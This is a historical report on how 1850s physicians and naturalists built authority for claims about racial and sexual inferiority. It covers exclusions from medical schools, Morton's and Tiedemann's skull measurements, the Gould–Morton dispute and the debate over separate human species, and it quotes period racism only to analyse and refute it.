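# Deference to 1850s scientific and medical authority on race and sex

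## Who counted as a scientific or medical expert around 1850

Around 1850 many naturalists and physicians in the United States and Europe taught that Black people were mentally inferior to white people, and that women's bodies made them unfit for study and public life. They taught this as professors, in medical journals and in large illustrated books. Abolitionists, campaigners for women's rights and others who disagreed had to argue against men with professional titles.

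Suppose that in 1855 one of these doubters could consult an AI assistant built to follow credentialed experts on any question of science or medicine. She believes that the races are equal in mental ability, or that women can learn anatomy as well as men can, and she asks whether she is right. The assistant's answer depends on whom it counts as an expert, and so on who granted credentials at the time and who received them.

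In this report, deference means adopting or repeating a claim because experts hold it, without judging the evidence for it oneself. A credentialed expert is someone with the degrees, posts, publications or society memberships that a period treats as proof of expertise, and may be wrong. Consensus is agreement among most credentialed experts on a stated claim. The claim must be stated because experts may broadly agree on one claim and disagree on a related one. For example, naturalists who took white superiority for granted still disagreed about whether the human races had separate origins. A dissenter is anyone, credentialed or not, who rejects a claim that most credentialed experts accept.

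### Physicians

Medicine had more formal credentials than science, but state governments had largely stopped certifying them, so an assistant in 1855 would have had no official register of physicians to check. Two-thirds of the states had medical licensing laws by 1825 and repealed most of them between 1830 and 1850 (LSE Business Review, *A free market for medical care*, 2019). Sandvick (2013), in *Licensing American Physicians*, describes the early laws as mostly giving physicians a way to collect payment from patients, and finds no true licensing laws before the 1870s.

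Rival schools of medicine granted degrees around 1850, so a medical degree alone did not settle who was an expert. Sandvick counts three main sects: the Regulars, who made up the established profession; the homeopaths, who followed the German physician Samuel Hahnemann and gave extremely diluted remedies; and the Eclectics, who relied heavily on plants. None of the three could show that its patients did better. Even a degree from a regular school did not prove much learning. Many American schools offered little clinical experience, and some of their graduates could barely read, according to Cools (2021), in *The Life and Work of James McCune Smith (1813-1865)*.

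Once legislatures had stopped licensing doctors, medical societies decided whom to recognize. In 1850 a committee of the Massachusetts Medical Society judged homeopathic doctrine "untrue and unsafe" and refused to admit its followers for that reason. The American Medical Association, which regular physicians founded in 1847, tried to raise standards nationally. Sharmin, in *Southern Medicine at Penn Medical*, credits its "licensing regulations" with restoring public trust in doctors, but on Sandvick's dates the Association had no licences to give or withhold. It was a private body whose influence came from its members' standing. Its president in 1857–58 was Paul Eve, a Georgia surgeon and professor. The slave schedule of 1850 listed fifteen women as his property, and he gained part of his surgical experience by operating on Black patients.

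Medical schools and journals connected northern and southern physicians. Sharmin reports that southerners made up more than half of the University of Pennsylvania's medical students in the 1850s, and physicians from both regions kept in touch afterwards through letters and journals. So a physician's opinion on race, published in Philadelphia or New Orleans, circulated with the same marks of authority as an opinion on fevers.

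### Ethnologists

Ethnology, the study of human races, their origins and their differences, had no formal credential, not even one as loose as the medical degree. Donohue (2009), in *Samuel Morton, Josiah Nott, and the Origins of the ‘American School’*, points out that the United States had no generally recognised body that could grant expertise in the subject, and nothing with the standing of Britain's Royal Society. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which geologists and naturalists set up in 1848, gave men of science a regular meeting at which to read papers, but it certified no one as an ethnologist. Reputation came from a small set of periodicals, the publications of a few institutes, a few academic posts and a supply of specimens. These reinforced one another. A naturalist whose book won praise could draw on more correspondents, who sent him more specimens for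 a fuller and more impressive book.

Samuel George Morton (1799–1851), a Philadelphia physician and professor of anatomy, made his name with *Crania Americana* (1839), a study of Native American skulls. He kept receiving skulls until no other naturalist could match his collection. In 1866 the physician J. Aitken Meigs attributed Morton's authority to this collection, to his reputation as both a naturalist and a physician, and to his high office in the Academy of Natural Sciences of Philadelphia. Meigs added that hardly anyone had ever examined the skulls to test Morton's conclusions. *Comment II on “Gould versus Morton”* (2011) reprints the passage.

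Meigs called it a "scientific dogma" that nearly all the native peoples of the Americas shared one type of skull. Yet Louis Agassiz, the Swiss-born Harvard zoologist and one of the most eminent naturalists alive, had used it as an established fact in his own theory. If Meigs is right, Agassiz was deferring to Morton in the strict sense given above, and a reader who treated the two men as independent sources on this point was counting evidence from one skull collection twice.

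In 1847 Morton went beyond his work on skulls and read a paper to the Academy arguing that crosses between different species could be fertile. The *American Journal of Science and Arts* printed it. John Bachman, a Lutheran minister and respected naturalist in Charleston, answered with a book in 1850. Their dispute bore on whether humans formed one species. Donohue reads it as a contest over standing as well, because if a student of skulls could correct the naturalists on what a species was, he could claim to speak about the whole order of nature.

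After Morton died, others took over the authority he had built. Josiah Nott, an Alabama physician, and George Gliddon, a former American diplomat in Egypt who had supplied Morton with skulls, wrote *Types of Mankind* (1854) with several collaborators and included an essay by Agassiz. They praised Morton's "genius", treated papers he had meant to be limited in scope as parts of a finished system, and presented themselves as his pupils. According to Donohue, Nott was the real founder of what came to be called the American School, and he founded it partly to become an authority himself.

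Other historians, including Stephen Jay Gould and Bruce Dain, explain the school mainly by racial prejudice. Donohue answers that white supremacy was for Nott "a means rather than an end", but such a motive is hard to prove from published books. The two explanations could well both be true. A reader in 1855 would have seen a large volume by a physician and his learned colleagues, with a Harvard professor among the contributors and a famous anatomist, by then dead, as its patron, but she could not have seen either motive on the title page.

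### Who could earn the credentials

The men who ran the schools and societies also decided who could join them. Columbia College refused James McCune Smith (1813–1865), a brilliant pupil born into slavery in New York, because he was Black. Cools found no written rule behind the refusal, but an 1808 address shows that the founders of New York's College of Physicians and Surgeons, which later became Columbia's medical school, intended it for white men. In 1831 the medical school's president offered a Black student, John Brown, a diploma only if he signed a pledge to use it nowhere but in Liberia, the West African settlement for free Black Americans, and Brown refused.

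American medical schools were closed to McCune Smith, and he went to Scotland instead. He entered the University of Glasgow in 1832, took two arts degrees, and received his medical degree on 27 April 1837. The University of Glasgow's *180th anniversary for former slave James McCune Smith* reports that he applied to American medical schools before he left. Cools cites two contemporaries whose recollections suggest that his mentor intended him for the ministry and that he may have chosen medicine only later.

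As a young clerk in a Glasgow hospital for women with venereal disease, he published a criticism of a senior surgeon's silver nitrate treatment in the *London Medical Gazette*. He argued that the treatment was painful and did not work, using statistics from cases that the surgeon and others had published in the same journal. Back in New York, he used his training to dispute the federal census's figures for insanity among Black Americans in a memorial.

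James McCune Smith had a medical degree, a practice and publications when two founding Fellows of the New York Academy of Medicine nominated him for membership in February 1847. He met every criterion, according to Shaner's *NYAM's First Black Fellow*, but the Academy rejected him. The Academy's *Dr. James McCune Smith Receives Posthumous Fellowship* describes a series of procedural delays, then the excuse that accepting him would be "inexpedient". The Academy elected its first Black Fellow in 1936 and elected McCune Smith posthumously in 2018.

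Some Black students were admitted to American medical schools despite the exclusion. David Jones Peck graduated from Rush Medical College in Chicago in 1847, the first Black graduate of an American medical school according to the American College of Surgeons' *Black surgeons and surgery* (2021). John DeGrasse and Thomas White graduated from the Medical School of Maine in 1849. But Black students were often admitted on the expectation that they would practise abroad. Bowdoin College's *Medical Students* traces the Maine places to the American Colonization Society, which wanted Black doctors for Liberia, though neither man went. David McDonogh, born enslaved in Louisiana, studied at the College of Physicians and Surgeons under a similar scheme and practised in New York. He received his degree posthumously, some 170 years late, according to Moore's *After 170 years, a Posthumous Degree*. In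 1850 the same college expelled James Parker Barnett, McCune Smith's brother-in-law, for what the faculty called his "African blood", according to Columbia University's *Sources for Black and African American Medical History*.

Elizabeth Blackwell was the one celebrated exception among women, becoming in 1849 the first woman to earn a medical degree in the United States. When she applied to Geneva Medical College in upstate New York in 1847, the faculty were unsure what to do and left the decision to the students, who voted to admit her, some suspecting a hoax by a rival college. When the professor of anatomy later asked her to stay away from certain demonstrations, she wrote to the class that she was there simply as a student, and the class applauded.

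Martin Delany, a Black newspaper editor from Pittsburgh, applied to Geneva soon afterwards and was refused. *Blacks at Harvard* (Sollors, Titcomb and Underwood, 1993) reprints the historian Philip Cash's account of his experience. The University of Pennsylvania, Jefferson Medical College and Albany also refused him. The Berkshire Medical College in Massachusetts had already taken three Black students bound for Liberia, but it turned Delany down when he said he meant to practise at home. He then went in person to Oliver Wendell Holmes, dean of the Harvard Medical School, with letters from the two physicians who had trained him and two more signed by seventeen other physicians. Holmes admitted him that day.

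Harvard had just accepted two other Black students, Daniel Laing and Isaac Snowden, whom the Colonization Society was sponsoring. It had also given Harriot Hunt permission to attend lectures. Hunt was forty-five, had a medical practice in Boston, and had been applying since 1847, according to Harvard Medical School.

On 10 December 1850 the students met to object. About sixty of the 116 came to the afternoon session, which passed two sets of resolutions. The resolutions against Hunt stated, in the wording Time later printed, that "no woman of true delicacy" would listen to medical subjects in the company of men, and hardly anyone dissented. The resolutions against the Black students met strong opposition. The students who backed them claimed that the presence of an inferior race would give offence and lower the value of a Harvard degree. The Harvard Crimson's *Black Nationalists in December*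 quotes them as calling the three men people "whose company we would not keep in the streets".

The next day twenty-six students, calling themselves "students of science", signed a petition supporting the three Black students. Another twenty-two opposed the resolutions without supporting the three. Fourteen or fifteen students later signed a petition threatening to leave if the three stayed beyond the term. Hunt withdrew on the faculty's advice. On 26 December the faculty voted four to two that it was "inexpedient", the same word used in New York, to admit Black students after the current course. In a letter to the Colonization Society, the faculty explained that many students found mixed classes distasteful and that such classes harmed the school's interests.

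Cash thinks that Holmes could have persuaded the faculty to decide the other way, and Cash's petition counts support this view. When Snowden reapplied in 1853, seventy-five of 118 students backed him and only eight objected, but the faculty refused him again. Cash also found no great outcry at the time, although *Petition*, published in the abolitionist newspaper The Liberator in February 1851, asked readers to press Harvard's overseers to open every school "without distinction of color". A divided faculty gave way to a minority of its students, and no finding in anatomy or physiology decided the matter.

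The students had cited the supposed inferiority of Black men as a reason to keep them out of the profession, and excluding Black men left fewer physicians with reason to dispute that claim. Much the same was true of women. By 1855, Black people and women had almost no part in the experts' agreement about them, which affects how much weight that agreement deserves. An assistant that judged expertise by credentials would have found Blackwell's degree and a few others. It would have listed McCune Smith, who had three degrees and had published in journals, as one physician whom his city's academy had declined to admit. Delany left Harvard in March 1851 without a degree and returned to Pittsburgh. The assistant would have classed him as a layman, even though the city honoured him for his work in the cholera epidemic of 1854.

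## How skull measurements became a ranking of races

Naturalists of the period compared groups of people by measuring their skulls, a practice called craniometry, which gave the claim that Black people were mentally inferior much of its scientific credibility. Samuel George Morton supplied the best-known figures. He measured cranial capacity, the volume of the braincase, as a stand-in for brain size, and in 1839 he published averages for five races, with white people at the top. The historian James Poskett quotes London's *Monthly Review*, which in 1842 called Morton's book a "very valuable and curious contribution" to the natural history of man.

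To check whether the figures supported the claim, a reader in 1855 would have had to follow each of Morton's steps from the skulls to the ranking. Morton measured only when he filled the skulls, and he calculated the averages by arithmetic. Every other step relied on choices and beliefs that the skulls could not confirm.

### From the skull to the ranking

Morton began by collecting skulls. He wanted to study humans by comparative anatomy, as the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach had done, and the Dutch craniologist Jacob Elisa Doornik pressed him to publish a skull collection of his own, according to *Samuel George Morton and His (Paper) Skulls* (Sommer, 2024). In *Crania Americana*, Morton asked "gentlemen interested in the cause of science" to send him the skulls of all nations. One doctor sent him the heads of two Araucanian chiefs whom the Chilean army had killed in 1835,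 and others sent skulls from caves, burial mounds and Peruvian tombs. He borrowed more from friends. His averages therefore described the skulls that he and his contacts could obtain, and he had to assume that those skulls represented whole peoples.

Morton then sorted the skulls into Blumenbach's five races: Caucasian, Mongolian, Malay, American and Ethiopian (the period's term for Black Africans). He admitted that the system was "obviously imperfect" but adopted it anyway. He was already ranking the races' minds on the page where he introduced them, long before any table of skull capacities. He credited the Caucasian race with "the facility with which it attains the highest intellectual endowments" and called Mongolians "ingenious, imitative". *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) cites later research showing that human variation is mostly continuous and that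 most of it lies within populations, so the division into five races was also an assumption.

Morton measured the volume of the braincase by filling it with white pepper seed, a method devised by his friend John S. Phillips. He left out children and people he called idiots. According to the website Theories of Race, he then poured the seed back into a graduated cylinder to read off the volume. He later remembered the seed as mustard, but *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) notes that white peppercorns have been found inside his skulls. Seed packs down and varies in size, and Morton could not get consistent readings. By 1841 he was changing to lead shot an eighth of an inch across. He wrote that with shot, measurements of a skull of a hundred cubic inches would never vary by a single cubic inch. Anatomists were still worried about the choice of filling in 1868, when Jeffries Wyman wrote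 that water would be best if skulls did not leak.

Morton put the averages from the seed measurements in a note near the end of the book:

| Race, in Morton's terms | Skulls | Mean capacity (cubic inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 52 | 87 |
| Mongolian | 10 | 83 |
| Malay | 18 | 81 |
| American | 147 | 80 |
| Ethiopian | 29 | 78 |

Morton's printed table gave 82 cubic inches for the American race, which he corrected to 80 by hand in several copies. He published every individual figure only for the American skulls. He used ten skulls to represent most of Asia. The highest and lowest figures in the table differed by nine cubic inches, and Morton offered no test of how easily a gap of that size could arise by chance from which skulls were collected.

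In *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races and Families* (1849), Morton published a larger table than his 1839 one, using lead shot to measure 623 skulls, and the order below the top had changed. African skulls now averaged 83 cubic inches, above the Chinese at 82 and the American group at 79. The table gives 92 as the mean for the "Teutonic" family alone (Germans, English and Anglo-Americans), though Lewis and colleagues list it as the Caucasian mean for that year. Morton declined to give a Caucasian mean because Hindu and Egyptian skulls, which were small, made up too much of the group. He thought a properly balanced comparison would "probably" give 87 for Caucasians and 78 at most for the "Negro" group, exactly his figures from 1839. He had not done the calculation and said it might not be practicable, yet he took the estimate as confirming a difference of at least nine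 cubic inches.

The last stage was to treat skull capacity as a measure of intelligence, but Morton had no data for this because he never tested anyone's intelligence. In the dedication of *Crania Americana* he accepted that the brain is the organ of the mind, and promised to "present the facts unbiassed by theory". He also printed an essay by the Scottish phrenologist George Combe so that readers could apply phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals mental faculties, to every skull in the book. Lewis and colleagues doubt that Morton equated capacity with intelligence. Mitchell answers that Morton's opinion of each race's mental powers "rather neatly mirrors" the order of their skull sizes. Perhaps Morton never stated the equation outright because many naturalists already took it for granted.

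Morton's own figures did not fit the idea that brain size ranked intellect. In his 1839 figures, the North American tribes he called barbarous had brains five and a half cubic inches larger than those of the "demi-civilised" nations, which included the Peruvians and Mexicans. Morton found this "curious" and pointed out that the front of the skull took up slightly more of the whole in the demi-civilised nations, 42.3 per cent against 41.8. In his 1849 figures, the ancient Egyptians, whom he credited with the oldest civilisation of all, averaged three cubic inches less than his African skulls. He listed this among his findings and drew no conclusion from it. Ranking by brain size would have put the Egyptians below the Africans, whom he and his followers placed at the bottom.

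### Tiedemann's skulls and the opposite conclusion

In 1836, three years before *Crania Americana*, the Royal Society published a paper by Friedrich Tiedemann, who had measured the skulls of the same five races and concluded that they were equal. Tiedemann was professor of anatomy and physiology at Heidelberg and a foreign member of the Society, and his credentials were at least as good as Morton's. He was also a dissenter who set out to refute several naturalists, including Georges Cuvier, the most famous anatomist of the age.

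In *On the Brain of the Negro*, Tiedemann asked whether the brains of Black people differed in any essential way from those of Europeans, and whether they were more like an orangutan's. He weighed 248 skulls, first empty and then filled with dry millet seed, to find how much seed each held. He published every result and named the museum that held each skull so that anyone could repeat the work. He also dissected the brain of Honoré, a young Black man who had died of smallpox at Liège, and found no difference in its internal structure. He concluded that "neither anatomy nor physiology can justify" placing Black people below Europeans in morals or intellect.

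Tiedemann published no averages for the races. Mitchell calculated them from his tables, in apothecaries' ounces of millet seed:

| Group | Skulls | Mean | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 117 | 39.59 | 27.81 | 57.49 |
| Ethiopian | 41 | 37.17 | 24.96 | 54.32 |

Comparing the averages, as Morton did, shows that the Caucasian skulls held 2.42 ounces more, a difference of about 6 per cent. The Caucasian mean is the highest of the five and the Ethiopian mean the lowest, as in Morton's ranking.

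Tiedemann interpreted his results by comparing the two groups' ranges, which overlap from 27.81 to 54.32 ounces. Each range spans more than 29 ounces, about twelve times the difference between the averages. The largest African skull, that of an Ibo man who died in Sierra Leone, held more than all but one of the Caucasian skulls. Eleven of the 41 Ethiopian skulls exceeded the Caucasian average, and 34 of the 117 Caucasian skulls fell short of the Ethiopian average. Nobody could have identified a skull's group just from knowing that it held 38 ounces of seed.

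Mitchell points out that neither man defended his choice of statistic. The choice matters because an average hides the spread within a group, while a range depends only on the two most extreme skulls. Two ranges can overlap widely even when the averages differ, so Tiedemann went too far when he treated the overlap as proof that African skulls were "in general" no smaller. But the defenders of inequality needed far more than a difference in averages, because they wanted to say what Black people as such could learn or do. Even if capacity did measure intellect, the overlap would mean that many Black people surpassed many white people, and no rule about a whole race could follow.

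Tiedemann's and Morton's averages also agree less closely than accounts suggest. Penn Today's *A new take on the 19th-century skull collection of Samuel Morton* calls them "an almost perfect match". The same groups come first and last in both, but Native Americans are second in Tiedemann's data and fourth in Morton's, while Mongolians are the reverse. Tiedemann enlarged his sample to 489 skulls in 1837. On Mitchell's figures, the Ethiopian mean then rose to 37.59 ounces, just above the Malay mean of 37.53, which became the lowest, and the gap between Caucasian and Ethiopian skulls shrank to 1.89 ounces.

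Tiedemann shared Morton's weakest assumption, that mental ability depends on brain size. He wrote that there was "undoubtedly a very close connexion" between the absolute size of the brain and the powers of the mind, and he cited the heavy brain of Cuvier and the small brains of people with severe mental disability. He argued that the races had equal minds because their brains were equal in size, so anyone who worked out the averages could challenge him. The physician Andrew Combe, George Combe's brother, attacked his comparison in the *Phrenological Journal* in 1838, while John Bachman sided with Tiedemann and used his data in an 1850 reply to Morton. Tiedemann could have made a better argument from his own observation that elephants and whales have much bigger brains than people, which meant that size alone could not explain human intelligence.

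### Body size, sex and sampling

Elephants have large brains partly because they have large bodies, and larger people also tend to have larger brains. Penn Today reports Mitchell's view that there is "no meaningful way" to compare heads from around the globe without data on body size. Morton had no such data. Tiedemann recorded height and weight for some of the Europeans whose brains he weighed, but he could not do this for museum skulls, which came without bodies.

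Lewis and colleagues also cite research that traces most of the variation in cranial capacity between populations to climate. They add that Native American peoples, who lived at almost every latitude, show the full range of average capacities. Morton insisted that these peoples were a single race, but his Peruvians averaged 75 cubic inches and his northern tribes 84. That gap is as wide as the one between Caucasians and Ethiopians in his 1839 table.

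Different proportions of men and women can by themselves make the average skull measurements of two groups differ. In Tiedemann's tables, the skulls of European men average about 41 ounces and those of European women about 35. Suppose a collector takes two samples from that one population. If nine-tenths of the skulls in the first sample and half of those in the second are men's, the samples average 40.4 and 38 ounces. The difference of 2.4 ounces is as large as the gap between Tiedemann's Caucasians and Ethiopians.

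Tiedemann recorded sex, and women made up a similarly small part of both groups, so sex does not explain the gap he found between them. Morton's case is harder to judge because he averaged the sexes together, and nobody can sex a skull reliably by eye. Lewis and colleagues argue that he could hardly have used sex to skew his results, since he mostly did not know which skulls were male or female. That clears him of manipulation, but his samples could still have been unbalanced by sex.

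The choice of which peoples to count within a race affected the ranking most. Tiedemann's Caucasian men included 77 Europeans, who averaged about 41.3 ounces, and 24 men from Asia, among them Hindus, Georgians and Sinhalese, who averaged about 36.1. His 38 African men averaged about 37.8, more than the Asian men he counted as Caucasian. If his sample had included 77 men from Asia and 24 from Europe, with the same group averages, the Caucasian average would have fallen from about 40.1 ounces to 37.3, below the African average. Morton recognized the problem enough to withhold a Caucasian mean in 1849, but he kept the ranking.

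Later writers ranked the races in a different order. *How "Caucasoids" got such big crania and why they shrank*, a 2001 article in Current Anthropology, traces rankings based on skull size from Morton to the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who from the 1980s combined skull sizes with IQ scores and put East Asians at the top. The article connects each ranking with the politics of its time, such as the height of European empire in the nineteenth century. The timing alone is weak evidence that politics caused the rankings, but their changing order makes them poor evidence of a fixed natural hierarchy.

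### The dispute over Morton's bias

Modern debate about Morton has mostly concerned a narrower question, whether his prejudice distorted his measurements. Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist and historian of science, started it with a 1978 article in *Science* arguing that it had, and repeated the charge in his best-selling 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. Gould compared Morton's seed averages with the later shot averages, which he accepted as accurate, without measuring any skulls himself. The shot averages were higher for every group, by 5.4 cubic inches for African skulls, 2.2 for Native American skulls and only 1.8 for Caucasian skulls.

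Gould thought the seed explained it, because seed packs down under pressure and shot does not. In the scene he imagined, Morton picks up a large African skull, "fills it lightly and gives it a few desultory shakes", and then presses extra seed into a small Caucasian one. Gould supposed that Morton did this unconsciously, since a deliberate cheat would hardly have published so much of his data. He also accused Morton of making arithmetical slips and changing his samples to suit his expectations. After correcting for all this, Gould found no differences worth mentioning between the races.

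In 1988 J. S. Michael remeasured many of the skulls and judged Morton's figures accurate overall. The study had little effect. Lewis and colleagues reached a similar verdict but thought Michael's study too flawed to be informative.

"The Mismeasure of Science" (2011) reported new measurements of 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published a capacity. The researchers found that he had got seven significantly wrong, about 2 per cent, and that his mistakes did not favour white skulls. Of the three skulls whose capacity he overstated most, one was an Egyptian skull he had classed as "Negro" and another was African. The researchers also found errors in Gould's work. Gould had claimed that Morton never reported averages for separate Native American peoples, but Morton had done so at least twelve times. Gould's own average for Native Americans, 86 cubic inches, left out skulls under a rule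 that he applied to no other group. The researchers concluded that Morton's methods had kept his prejudices from biasing his results.

Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that remeasuring the skulls had missed the point, because Gould had never doubted the measurements with shot. His evidence was the difference between the seed and shot measurements, and another accurate set of shot-like measurements could not show how Morton had handled seed in 1839. Their logic is right, but it is less fair to the rest of the 2011 paper, which did discuss the seed. Lewis and colleagues had objected that Gould was guessing which skulls Morton measured in 1839, and that the measurements of individual Native American skulls had changed by anything from a loss of 10 cubic inches to a gain of 12. But the dispute depended on the seed measurements for individual African and Caucasian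 skulls, which neither side had.

Mitchell found some of them in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue, where Morton had handwritten capacities that differed from the shot figures he later published for the same skulls. Two of the handwritten capacities were for skulls that belonged to Combe, which Morton had measured for *Crania Americana* but never owned. This helps to date the notes to the period when Morton was measuring with seed. Mitchell could compare seed and shot figures for 42 skulls, in addition to the 111 Native American skulls for which Morton had published both.

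| Group | Gould's estimate of the rise (cubic inches) | Rise in skulls with both figures | Skulls with both figures | Skulls measured for 1839 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | +5.4 | +1.9 | 5 | 29 |
| Caucasian | +1.8 | +3.4 | 22 | 52 |
| Native American | +2.2 | +2.2 | 111 | 147 |

In the recovered figures, seed had understated the capacity of the Caucasian skulls by more than that of the African ones, the opposite of Gould's pattern. Mitchell also explains how Gould could have gone wrong. By Gould's count, only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of the 49 Caucasian skulls from 1839 were available for Morton to remeasure, because the rest had been on loan. Gould was therefore comparing averages from two different sets of skulls, and the change of sample could explain part, perhaps all, of the rise he found.

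Figures survive for only five of the 29 African skulls, though, and Morton may not have copied out a typical selection. Red wax stains in the catalogue mark where he attached slips of paper, now lost, that may have held more figures. Mitchell therefore allows that Gould's charge "may yet stand". But for the measurements of the African skulls of 1839 to have risen by 5.4 cubic inches on average, the missing 24 would have to average a rise of about 6.1, when the largest rise among the five known skulls is 4. For the Caucasian skulls to average 1.8, the missing 30 would have to average about 0.6, close to the smallest rise among the 22 known. Both could be true, but it seems unlikely. Phillips, or whoever else helped with the seed, would also have to have shared the bias.

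Morton probably measured the skulls fairly, but his ranking was still unfounded. Lewis and colleagues treat the case as an example of science escaping the prejudices of its time, which is true only of how he filled the skulls. Carefully measuring their volume with lead shot could not show that the skulls represented the peoples they came from, that the five races were the right groups to average, or that a bigger braincase meant a better mind.

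Suppose a doubter in 1855 had suspected fraud and remeasured Morton's skulls in Philadelphia. If Lewis and colleagues are right, she would have confirmed nearly all his figures and might well have accepted his conclusions. To find the mistake, she had to question what he inferred from the figures, and the best help in print was Tiedemann's paper. She would not have learned of it from the books Morton published in his lifetime. Mitchell finds that he mentioned Tiedemann's skull research only in papers published after his death, in *Types of Mankind*.

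## The dispute over whether races were separate species

Morton ranked five races using skull measurements, but his figures could not show whether those races were varieties of one species or several species. Naturalists disputed this question in the late 1840s and the 1850s. Monogenism is the view that all humans share one origin and form one species. Polygenism is the view that the races had separate origins, and its defenders often concluded that the races were separate species. Almost everyone in the dispute believed that God had created each species, so in practice they were asking whether he had made one first human pair or many.

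Monogenism was the older orthodoxy, and Donohue counts Cuvier, Blumenbach and the Dutch anatomist Petrus Camper among its supporters. Morton, in *Letter to the Rev. John Bachman* (1850), recalled that when he took up ethnology about twenty years earlier, every book he could get taught descent from a single pair. Polygenism began as a heresy, which Keel (2013), in *Religion, polygenism and the early science of human origins*, traces to Isaac de La Peyrère, a French Calvinist who argued in 1655 that people had lived before Adam. Pope Alexander VII summoned him to Rome two years later and made him recant.

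### The fertility test

Monogenists argued that humans are one species because people of every race have children together, and those children can have children of their own. The argument relied on a rule from Buffon, the eighteenth-century French naturalist, that two animals belong to the same species if they can produce fertile offspring. A horse and a donkey are separate species under this rule because the mule they produce is nearly always sterile.

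Morton accepted that people of different races could have fertile children together, but he rejected the rule that only members of the same species could do so. In his 1847 paper he argued that some separate species also produce fertile young, and that the animals most easily domesticated do so most readily. He added that humans are the most domesticated animal. If he was right, fertile unions between the races were "no proof of the unity of the human species".

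Morton's best evidence came from Buffon, who had mated a dog with a she-wolf. She had four pups. A brother and sister among them produced four more, of which two grew up, and those two produced seven. A female from the litter of seven, mated with her father, had another four. Buffon then gave up because someone constantly had to keep ordinary dogs away from the hybrids. Morton thought the line could have continued indefinitely with more animals. The experiment counted against Buffon's rule if dogs and wolves were separate creations, as Morton assumed. But geneticists have since shown that dogs descend from wolves, so Buffon had crossed two branches of the same lineage.

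Morton sorted crosses into four degrees:

- hybrids that never breed;
- hybrids that breed only with one of the parent species;
- hybrids of clearly distinct species that breed among themselves, as Buffon's did;
- the unlimited fertility found in dogs, cattle, sheep, goats, horses and humans.

He admitted that he had very few examples of distinct species whose hybrids bred among themselves. One of his authorities, the Belgian naturalist Selys-Longchamps, had recorded twenty-four crosses among swans, geese and ducks, and all but three were sterile. Dogs, cattle and humans would have given him plenty of examples, but only if each descended from several species, which for humans was the point in dispute.

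John Bachman, the Charleston minister and naturalist, replied in a book in 1850. According to Donohue, Bachman began by checking Morton's sources, and traced a story about fertile mules to Mago, a Carthaginian writer on farming. Bachman could recall only two cases of mules giving birth in America, and those foals had been too feeble to live. He accused Charles Hamilton Smith, an English naturalist whom Morton cited constantly, of building theories "without a proper regard to facts". Morton had studied specimens of some of his bird species in Philadelphia, while Bachman had watched the living birds in a Paris aviary.

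Bachman also made the test stricter. He allowed that a few hybrids might have young, but said that their descendants either died out or bred back into one of the parent species. Nobody, he argued, had ever seen two species merge into a lasting new breed. The human races had formed lasting mixed populations many times, so he concluded that they must be varieties of one species. He attributed their differences in appearance to climate and to domestication, which he said had made humans more variable than any other animal. Donohue finds this the weak part of the book, because Bachman applies the ordinary law of hybrids to humans but exempts them from the ordinary limits on variation.

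The two men also argued about deference. Morton deferred to experts when they agreed with him. In his letter, he praised Bachman as standing "in the front rank of American Zoology" and was amazed that he would not accept the word of Buffon, the Dutch zoologist Temminck and Hamilton Smith. If such men were not to be believed, he wrote, "we may as well reject all human testimony at once". On whether the two kinds of camel were separate species, he followed Cuvier and the other leading zoologists, writing, "This authority is sufficient for me". But when Bachman quoted Richard Owen, the most admired anatomist in Britain, against fertile crosses, Morton answered that no man can be "equally great in every thing". He relied on Buffon for the wolf experiment, but thought a theory had blinded Buffon into putting camels in one species. Morton was more careful with the Spanish naturalist Azara, whom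 he had cited on South American wild cats breeding with house cats. When Bachman could not find the passage, Morton quoted it from an English translation, then volunteered that Azara was only repeating what others had told him.

Morton was largely right about Buffon's rule, since biologists now recognise many species that can produce fertile hybrids. But his challenge to the rule only weakened one argument for a single human species, and it gave no reason to think there were several. The polygenists needed positive evidence, and Josiah Nott, the Alabama physician, thought he could find it in the families of his patients.

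Nott had argued since 1843 that people of mixed race were true hybrids who would dwindle in vigour and fertility until they died out. In his *Types of Mankind* chapter, *Hybridity of Animals, Viewed in Connection with Mankind*, he wrote that on his daily rounds he had asked mixed-race women, free and enslaved, how many children they had and how many had survived, and that the conviction had become "indelibly fixed" in his mind. A doctor's patients are a poor sample for judging fertility, and Nott had published his conclusion a decade before this chapter appeared. His argument also fitted badly with Morton's. Morton had argued that fertility was no test of species, while Nott now treated low fertility as a sign of separate species, so between them they could defend separate species whether mixed-race families had many surviving children or few.

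### The argument from time

Nott's better argument was about time. In the 1830s George Gliddon had drawn attention to ancient Egyptian paintings that seemed to show the races looking just as they did in the nineteenth century. Most educated people still believed that humans had existed for about 6,000 years. In lectures in Mobile in 1844, Nott pointed out that monogenists therefore had to believe either that climate had produced all the races in the few centuries between Noah's flood and Moses, or that God had transformed people by a miracle. Keel grants that "Nott had a point", because nobody could yet explain how long the environment would take to change a people, or how children would inherit the change.

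The argument from Egyptian paintings worked only if humanity was young. Keel includes Morton among the polygenists who did not question humanity's youth, but in a letter of 1850 Morton accepted that people had lived on earth for "thousands of centuries". If they had, the paintings showed only that the races had changed little in the last few thousand years.

### Agassiz and separate creation

Louis Agassiz, who had once defended the common origin of humanity, tried to make the fertility test irrelevant. *Josiah C. Nott, George R. Gliddon, Louis Agassiz*, from Theories of Race, attributes his change of mind partly to his distaste for the manners of Black hotel staff in Philadelphia, the first Black people he had met. Agassiz wrote that his opinions had been forming for ten years, since his work on fossil fishes. In 1850 he told a scientific meeting in Charleston that the races did not come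 from a single pair. That July he published his case in the *Christian Examiner*, a Boston religious magazine.

Agassiz's *The Diversity of Origin of the Human Races* begins by treating the unity of mankind and its origin as separate questions. He wrote that all humans share reason, conscience and an upright body, which made them one kind of being even if they had no common ancestor. He was willing to call them one species, but he thought a single species could begin in many places. Brook trout in the Pyrenees, the Alps and Norway looked identical to him, and he could not see how fish had crossed between those waters, so he concluded that God had created the same trout separately in each. He called it "ludicrous" to think that birds had carried the eggs. He believed that people had likewise appeared in large numbers in their own regions, writing that "men must have originated in nations,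 as the bees have originated in swarms".

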